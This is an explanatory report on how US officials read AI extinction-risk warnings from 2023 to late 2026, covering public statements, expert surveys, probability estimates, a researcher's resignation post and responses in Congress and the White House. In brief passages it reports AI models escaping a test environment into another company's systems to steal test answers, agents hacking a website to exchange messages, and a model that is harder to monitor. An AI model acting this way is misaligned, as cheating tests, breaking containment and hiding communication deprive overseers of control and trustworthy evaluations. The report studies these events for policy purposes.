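# How policymakers interpret extinction-risk warnings about AI, and why the same warnings lead to calls for restraint or acceleration

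## What the warnings say and how they reach officials

Since 2023, leading AI scientists, the heads of AI companies and many of their employees have told governments that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone. Here, an extinction-risk warning is any public or private statement that advanced AI could cause the death of all or nearly all humans. Existential risk is a wider term that also covers a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. Officials have drawn opposite conclusions from these warnings. Some want to limit the building of advanced AI, some want their own country to build it first, and some think the warning is wrong or that the people giving it have a commercial motive.

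The warnings mostly concern systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. The central fear is loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. A second fear is that people will use AI to build biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure.

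### Three public statements

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The statement carried weight because of who signed it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

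The sentence contains no policy proposal. Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in AI development. Elon Musk signed it, but TIME reported that the most powerful people at the AI companies did not and that many critics called the pause implausible. Leaving out a remedy probably made the May statement easier for company heads to sign. It also left officials to work out what a "global priority" requires.

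The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risks, went much further on October 22, 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". The coalition was far more political than the one of 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Soon after the release, the institute's newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of seven former members of Congress from both parties.

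Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, told the institute that this demand is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it might cause extinction. Anyone drafting a bill from the text would also have to decide what it covers. In the statement, the institute describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the press release the threshold is only "most" of them, which is a much lower bar.

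Employees of the leading AI developers published the third statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28, 2026, and more than 1,200 of them had signed it by the next day. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask only that the US government support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

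The signers do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

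OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. The signers were a senior but small part of the workforce. By one count, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the July letter. It was central to the 2023 warning, but by 2025 it was no longer part of the demand and came last in a list of dangers in the preamble. Mowshowitz defends leaving the word out of the July letter because this let people sign without endorsing any particular view of how bad things could get. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, objects to the omission. He suspects that an outside reader will take "emerging risks" to mean hacking incidents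 like the one at Hugging Face, while some signers mean machines that replace humanity. Both describe the same tradeoff, which is a problem for officials because the warnings with the most impressive signatures tend to be the least specific about the danger.

### Four claims in one warning

A full extinction-risk warning contains four claims: AI will become extremely powerful, it may escape human control, this may happen soon, and something can be done about it. An official can accept some of these and reject others, and the combination strongly affects which policy they favor. An official who expects powerful AI but no loss of control has a strong reason to want to get the technology first. One who expects both, but not until 2070, can leave the problem to later officials. The fourth claim is about efficacy, the belief that an available action would work and that one is able to take it. An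 official who accepts the other three claims but not this one may decide that rivals will build the technology regardless, and that it is better to be ahead of them.

Experts also accept some of the claims in these warnings and reject others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and asked about the claims separately. Of these, 42% agreed that AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. While 51% expected drives toward self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, 35% thought people can always turn a misbehaving AI off. And 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% said such risks are generally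 overstated. Those last two shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must hold both views. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are rough.

Field found that the answers cluster around two views of future AI. People who see it as a controllable tool tend to think the risks are overstated, trust that it can be switched off, and want AGI sooner. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect it to try to preserve itself and to favor caution. The first group was also less familiar with AI safety research, though a survey like this cannot show whether unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern or follows from it.

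More facts about present-day AI may not settle disagreements about extinction risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and causes, but seldom about what is true now. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers only what guests said aloud, and podcast guests are not legislators. Still, demonstrations of what today's models can do give officials no direct evidence on either question.

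The forecasts are far apart. The July 2026 signers wrote that automated AI research might be close. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047 as their median year for AGI as the institute defines it. These are different milestones, but they convey very different levels of urgency to a legislator deciding whether to act this session.

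### What a stated probability means

Warnings often come with a number, which people in the field call p(doom). The number expresses a degree of belief. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction finds it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Researchers can't calculate this chance the way an airline regulator divides crashes by flights, because there is no record of past civilizations that built superintelligence. The figure summarizes arguments, analogies and intuitions, and two careful people can reach very different figures from the same evidence.

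Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, recorded how such judgments changed. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI threatens extinction, then answered questions and counterarguments for most of an hour. Before and after the event, 89 audience members estimated the probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend and the speaker co-wrote the study, so the levels don't measure what the general public believes. Still, the estimates changed after about an hour of argument, which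 could not have changed a measured quantity such as a crash rate.

The published numbers are also answers to different questions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several that circulated in September 2026, and Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two higher ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what a standing panel of AI experts predicted in May and June 2026.

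| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when, and on what assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023, in Kestin and Soares | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | Median 2% | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100, if AI progress is slow |
| The same panel | Median 10% | The same | By 2100, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid |
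| Geoffrey Hinton, in Axios | 10–20% | Extinction | No date given |
| Dario Amodei, in Axios | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | No date given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in Klainerman | About 50% | Extinction | No date given |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, in Klainerman | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

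An official could quote almost any figure from this list as "what the experts think". In the first row, half of the researchers answered 5% or less, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%, more than three times the median. In the second and third rows, the assumed speed of progress makes a fivefold difference. "Catastrophe" can also mean much less than extinction. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, where "catastrophic" meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean permanent disempowerment.

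Clearer definitions would not remove the disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked through the same question together. The concerned experts put the risk at 20% and the skeptical forecasters put it at 0.12%. Public figures disagree even more. According to Field, Yampolskiy puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

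Even when people agree on a number, it can mean different things to the person who gives it and the person who hears it. Axios observed that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside compare it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug, and by that standard 10% is intolerable.

### How the warnings arrive

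Warnings seldom reach officials in their original form. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman his old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

Similarly, a week after the July 2026 letter appeared, Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it in a press statement, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He cited "serious warnings from the people building" AI models and incidents in which models had escaped and hacked real organizations. He concluded that "clear, mandatory rules of the road" were needed on national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity, whereas the signers had asked for international tools to control the pace of development.

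News coverage is faster and cruder than either route. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, drew over 110 million views, and millions of people learned from it for the first time that AI researchers estimate the odds of human extinction. Private briefings followed. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators together for one on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

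Legislators also warn each other and the AI laboratories. On September 16, 2026, a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to respond to recent "warning shots" before true catastrophes occur, as FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). Earlier that month, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to work together. In an appeal posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe.

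Constituents' views reach officials through calls and letters, and through polls that advocates often pay for. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute in which 70% of US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence. Alongside the 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute released its own poll, in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In February 2026 the institute began a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI safety rules. The AI companies also have lobbyists, so an office may hear a warning about extinction from a firm's chief executive and, in the same month, hear from that firm's staff about the wording of a bill.

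The people who must assess these warnings have little time and, usually, no technical training. A member of the US House may employ up to 18 permanent staff, who cover every subject from farm policy to defense and also answer the mail. Congress once had its own agency for studying new technologies, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. An aide who wants to know whether a 10% estimate deserves any weight will often ask a company, an academic or an advocacy group, and many of those have already taken a side.

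### Restraint, acceleration and discounting

Officials' responses fall into three broad types. Restraint is policy that limits the building or release of advanced AI, from mandatory testing to a pause or a ban. Acceleration is policy meant to speed up the building of advanced AI or remove limits on building it. Discounting means giving a warning little weight because of doubts about its content, evidence or source.

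The same official may combine these responses. Restraint and acceleration are government actions, while discounting is a judgment about a message and is compatible with either. A senator who dismisses talk of extinction can still vote for mandatory testing because of cyberattacks. A minister can believe the warning but fund a national AI program because of the race argument, which holds that a country must not slow down because a rival would then reach advanced AI first. The Trump administration has declared winning the AI race a goal. Yet in June and July 2026, as Nolan reported, it restricted the most advanced American models: Anthropic had to suspend two of them for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another.

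## The September 2026 warnings and the official responses

In the second week of September 2026, dozens of American officials reacted to the same warning. Some called for emergency action, others said the United States must stay ahead of China, and the president called the danger a hoax.

Congress had paid the subject little attention just before that. Irwin (2026) reported on September 4, in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, that the Senate was in recess until September 14 even as AI incidents accumulated. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than its earlier models. Reuters had also revealed that OpenAI agents hacked into a German website in May and used it to exchange messages.

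### Coxon's post and his colleagues' replies

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Reporters singled out his claim that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people who sound measured in the press had expressed fear to him in private.

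That line is a claim about what other people believe, and it gives no probability. Coxon also explained why those people keep building. He wrote that many at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake. He said people at Anthropic have, but they think they must get there first because no one else will act responsibly, which is the race argument applied to companies instead of countries.

Coxon wrote little in the thread about what governments should do. He was optimistic that American laboratories could agree to pace their work, and thought that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He wrote that the final push toward superintelligence "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", but he addressed his closing appeal to laboratory researchers. He asked nothing of Congress, so lawmakers who wanted to respond had to devise a remedy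 themselves.

Coxon told Axios the next day that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay six before their shares vest (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still holds equity in OpenAI, though that stake would presumably lose value if governments acted on his warning. Leaving before his shares vested makes it harder to dismiss his post as advertising, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to do so to grow.

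Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both still worked at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger leads the company's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet, Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that it "could happen in the next few years". Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable".

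Officials heard several related claims that week. Coxon reported his colleagues' fears about the period to 2030, Hubinger gave a personal probability for a longer period, and Marks gave a short timescale without a number. News coverage presented these claims as a single warning from Anthropic insiders.

### The first responses

Congress was not meeting that week, so members responded on X, on television and in interviews. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by Friday dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously." Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to call a special session on AI and the country's future. Neither statement proposed a specific policy, and members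 could take the warning seriously without having a view on testing, pauses or bans.

Others pointed to work they had already begun. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told the talk show *The View* about a bill on AI's "catastrophic risks" that he was drafting with Republican leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, demanded details of the Hugging Face hack. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce his ban on superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bill to require a human-activated "kill switch" in AI systems.

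Lieu supported the bill out of urgency, but his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, saw it as a careful way to keep AI development going. "We need AI to flourish," Moran wrote, and he called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" to reduce the risks.

Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that regulating AI was "so straightforward" because everyone, including the industry, wanted it. Cutting the deficit, he said, would take decades and a great deal of courage. He blamed Johnson for not caring.

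Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee, a temporary panel focused on AI. Lieu had privately pitched the same idea to House Democratic leaders. Not everyone who backed the idea believed the warning. The top Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. But this lawmaker favored a select committee because it would be "a waste" to have staff learn a great deal about AI when another panel could do that work.

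The lawmaker doubted the prediction because it was extreme, and the same report includes no objection to any step in Coxon's reasoning. A researcher who sincerely expects an extreme outcome can't easily overcome that kind of doubt.

Republican leaders in the House gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. Johnson planned to bring a narrow bill about data centers to the floor the following week, but no broader AI legislation.

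The Pentagon rejected the warnings. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, told a defense industry conference that they amounted to a fear of data centers and change, dressed up in well-written tweets. He thought that competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could manage the risks, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. At the time, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon for labeling it a supply chain risk, and Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other providers. The Pentagon therefore had reasons to distrust Anthropic's staff before any of them wrote about extinction, though this does not make Michael's argument wrong.

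In Europe, the Commission called for global rules ahead of President Donald Trump's meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, later that month.

### Trump's statements from September 10 to 15

Over these days, Trump denied that AI threatens humanity, argued that the country must not lose to China, and briefly accepted that AI needs some regulation. News reports often treated these three separate claims as one.

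On Thursday, September 10, as Trump left Dallas, reporters asked him whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He worried that the country would end up "in a very bad position" if it lost the AI race. He put the American lead over China at about a year, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026).

On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing AI development, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed. The next day, in Ireland, Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns about AI (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). He acknowledged a need for some regulation, without giving specifics, and said he did not want to give up the American edge over China (PBS News,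 *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

On Monday, September 14, Trump hardened his denial on Truth Social. He wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and compared it to the investigation into his campaign's ties with Russia. He also said that Xi had just announced that Beijing would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Geo News carried the Reuters account in *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026).

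He was less consistent about regulation. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But he also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and that his administration had used it to stop people like Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026).

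On Tuesday, September 15, Johnson announced that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. At the same press conference he called fears that AI would wipe out humanity overstated and said the companies could slow down by themselves if they wished: "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he ruled out a moratorium because, he said, the country would "lose our edge to China".

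Trump's claim that extinction risk is a hoax and his appeal to competition with China support the same policy, but they are separate arguments. If the risk is a hoax, slowing down has drawbacks and no safety benefit, whatever China does. Someone who relies only on the China argument can accept that the danger is real, but then has to explain why losing the race would be worse than continuing it. Trump used both arguments. His September 13 remark about regulation is consistent with his September 14 posts if he meant powers he already held. In those posts, he rejected new limits on AI companies while taking credit for limits his own administration had imposed.

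Trump and Landsman also drew opposite lessons from AI leaders' requests for regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he treated the requests as a sign that something was wrong. Landsman thought they removed the usual obstacle to passing a law.

The Chinese government was also less relaxed than Trump suggested. On September 13 its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI endangered China's national security, and he singled out American models with advanced hacking abilities. But Chen feared foreign powers using AI against China, and that fear could justify racing to develop AI as easily as slowing down.

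Some Republicans publicly disagreed with Trump. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted companies to work out how to regulate themselves before Congress turned some of their rules into law. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on governments and companies to act urgently against "unprecedented risks".

### The last weeks before the election

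The bill that Cruz was drafting with Thune and Klobuchar had the best prospects in September. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, the negotiators were again disagreeing about how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). On September 15, Thune said he still thought the bill was the right approach but wondered whether it would get "any traction". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote, citing the short time left and other priorities. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that day.

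By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that their committee would not act before the election. Any markup, where a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said. The bill had gone from possible introduction to a standstill in 19 days, while public attention to extinction risk was at its highest.

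The House had even less time, with only four working days left before Election Day when Coxon posted. All four were in the following week, before a six-week recess. Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI in those days, and told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

In the time that remained, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed leaders for a vote on their bill for a federal program to test advanced AI. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that recent hacks by rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do to computer networks. The quoted passage did not mention extinction.

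Sanders held his private briefing for senators on September 16. The announced speakers were Hinton, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Tegmark said afterward that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He had been campaigning for that, so his impression is weak evidence of how the senators reacted.

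Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate on September 16 for unanimous consent to pass a kill-switch bill that would give companies, not the government, control of the switch. Unanimous consent was the fastest route available because it lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote, but a single objection stops it. Kennedy considered anything more ambitious impossible before the midterms and probably during the lame duck, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal AI agency, as PBS News reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

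The White House and the Senate both dealt with the question on September 29. Trump, Johnson and several Cabinet members had lunch with technology executives, including Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and the executives had signed. It makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and lists steps for doing so. It also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people."

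Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards. He said every member he had talked to, in both parties, thought Congress needed to act. Cruz objected, which was enough to block the bill.

Cruz said that he shared the concerns about AI safety. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he objected to the bill because he thought it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that Congress should not legislate hastily. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing patchwork of state AI laws, and he described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. Cruz and Warner could agree that AI might cause a catastrophe and still disagree on all of these points, so another warning about the size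 of the danger would not obviously have brought them closer.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said the Senate should return to Washington before the election if AI caused a "catastrophic event", and otherwise take up the subject in the lame-duck session.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", though he had an interest in saying so. He has since called AI a national emergency and again urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

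Plans for new institutions have moved faster than plans for new rules. In September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to create Lieu's select committee if his party won. Some members privately resisted the idea because it might take work from existing committees, though most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support. By early December, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, was calling for a committee of both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress formed in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Moran, who had answered Coxon's post with a call for prudence, was launching a House caucus on AI safety and innovation with two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia.

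A caucus is a voluntary group of members with no power to write or pass bills. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), AI bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee. Amodei expected the next few months to be "an intense time for AI legislation". Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative from Kentucky, wrote that he didn't think Congress would ever act against AI companies, because they fund politicians' campaigns.

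### How much the warning explains

Coxon's post drew officials' attention, but there is much less evidence that it changed their positions. Sanders had already demanded in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause development, as TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026) reported. He and Casar had also announced their ban before Coxon resigned. The Cruz bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress, and Trump had long described AI as a race with China. These officials mostly used the warning to repeat policies they already had. Luna's call for a special session and Gallego's proposal for a select committee look more like direct responses.

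Party explains much of the pattern, since most of those demanding urgent action were Democrats and the most prominent skeptics were Republicans. But Luna, Hawley and Tillis each broke with their party's leaders in some way, and the committee member who thought Coxon was wrong was a Democrat. Republicans also controlled Congress, so Democrats could demand a law they could not pass and then campaign on the lack of one. Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, called AI a top priority for the next Congress and said Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing.

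The lack of a law is hard to interpret because the House had only four working days, too few for almost any major bill. Even a Congress that fully believed Coxon might not have passed one. But Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would give China the lead. He did not cite a lack of time, and his reasons would apply just as well if the House had more working days.

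Real incidents also occurred around the time of the warnings. The Hugging Face attack came before Coxon's post, and Coxon cited it as a reason to hope that the laboratories would cooperate. Hawley and Blumenthal relied on such attacks when they asked for a vote. Amodei's essay appeared four days after the post, and Trump made his angriest statements after the essay, attacking Amodei by name. We cannot tell from this record how officials would have reacted to Coxon without the rogue-agent incidents, or to those incidents without Coxon.

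The public record is also selective. Reporters quote members who say something striking, and "dozens" is a small part of Congress's 535 voting members. Private views may differ from public ones in either direction.

Two findings hold despite these problems. Within about a week, officials who had heard the same few sentences variously endorsed a ban, a committee, self-regulation and a faster race, so the warning alone did not determine the policy. Three months of unusual public alarm also had not produced a federal law restraining advanced AI. A law in 2027 would be just as hard to trace to Coxon, because it would come from a new majority with a full calendar and, very likely, more incidents to cite.

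## Officials who read the warnings as a reason for restraint

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is helping to launch the new House caucus on AI safety, thinks even a small chance of extinction is reason for Congress to act. "Even if there's just a one in a 1000 chance," he has said, "one in a 1000 happens." He has also said Congress should not ignore thoughtful people such as Geoffrey Hinton who worry about the end of humanity.

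Beyer's argument depends on the loss being both enormous and irreversible. One chance in a thousand of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths. Governments usually make a technology safer by learning from its accidents, as they did with aircraft, but nobody could learn from extinction. But the same reasoning would justify action against any catastrophe, however far-fetched, and slowing AI has drawbacks too, such as delaying medical treatments. He therefore needs some reason to think that the danger is real.

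Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, expects people alive today to see a new species more intelligent than humans. He says this last happened about 50,000 years ago, when our ancestors met the Neanderthals, and adds, "It did not work out so well for the Neanderthals." The comparison makes it easier to see how a more capable species could displace another without intending to. But Neanderthals did not design our ancestors, while AI companies choose how to train their systems and can test them before release. Sherman's comparison is worrying only if the companies can't use those advantages to stay in control.

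Bernie Sanders bases his case for restraint on the companies' own admissions. If their leaders acknowledge that they are losing control, he told reporters, "it is irresponsible in my view to allow them to move forward" (Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). He and Greg Casar also cite the companies' promises. Meta said it would "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, OpenAI said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling" of models that outpaced its safeguards. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the two lawmakers say that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. Casar adds that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

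The admissions are good evidence that companies cannot fully control their current systems. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers is still far from one that could kill everyone. Casar responds that AI is changing quickly. It took four years to get from the first version of ChatGPT to models that he says nobody can properly control.

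Supporters of restraint also doubt that any company will stop by itself, and Dario Amodei agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks worse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that point but observes that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he concludes that the industry should not police itself. If he is right, even a sincere chief executive is a poor choice to set the pace, and only a law that binds every competitor would be enough.

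### From disclosure to a treaty

People who want restraint can ask for very different measures. The table lists the main ones, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the American proposals that would make each one binding.

| Measure | What it involves | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies publish safety plans or report incidents | Included in several of the proposals below |
| Testing | Government or outside experts examine advanced models | Hawley–Blumenthal bill; FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's draft bill |
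| Shutdown capability | Companies must be able to turn a model off, and officials may order them to | Lieu–Moran bill |
| Licensing | Companies need official approval before release | Sanders–Casar bill, once its pause ends |
| Timed wait | Companies wait a fixed period before using a new model to build the next | Amodei's November plan |
| Pause | Companies stop developing advanced systems until a condition is met | Sanders–Casar bill |
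| Ban | Nobody may build a defined kind of system | Sanders–Casar bill |
| Treaty | Countries accept common limits and check each other's compliance | Sanders–Casar bill, which directs the government to seek one |

The order is only approximate. A company might prefer a 60-day wait to a licensing system in which approval could take a year. A treaty can also be weak if it only requires governments to exchange information.

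Some proposals stop short of binding rules. In September, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. The guidelines would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams. A month earlier, Gottheimer had called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road".

### The bills in Congress

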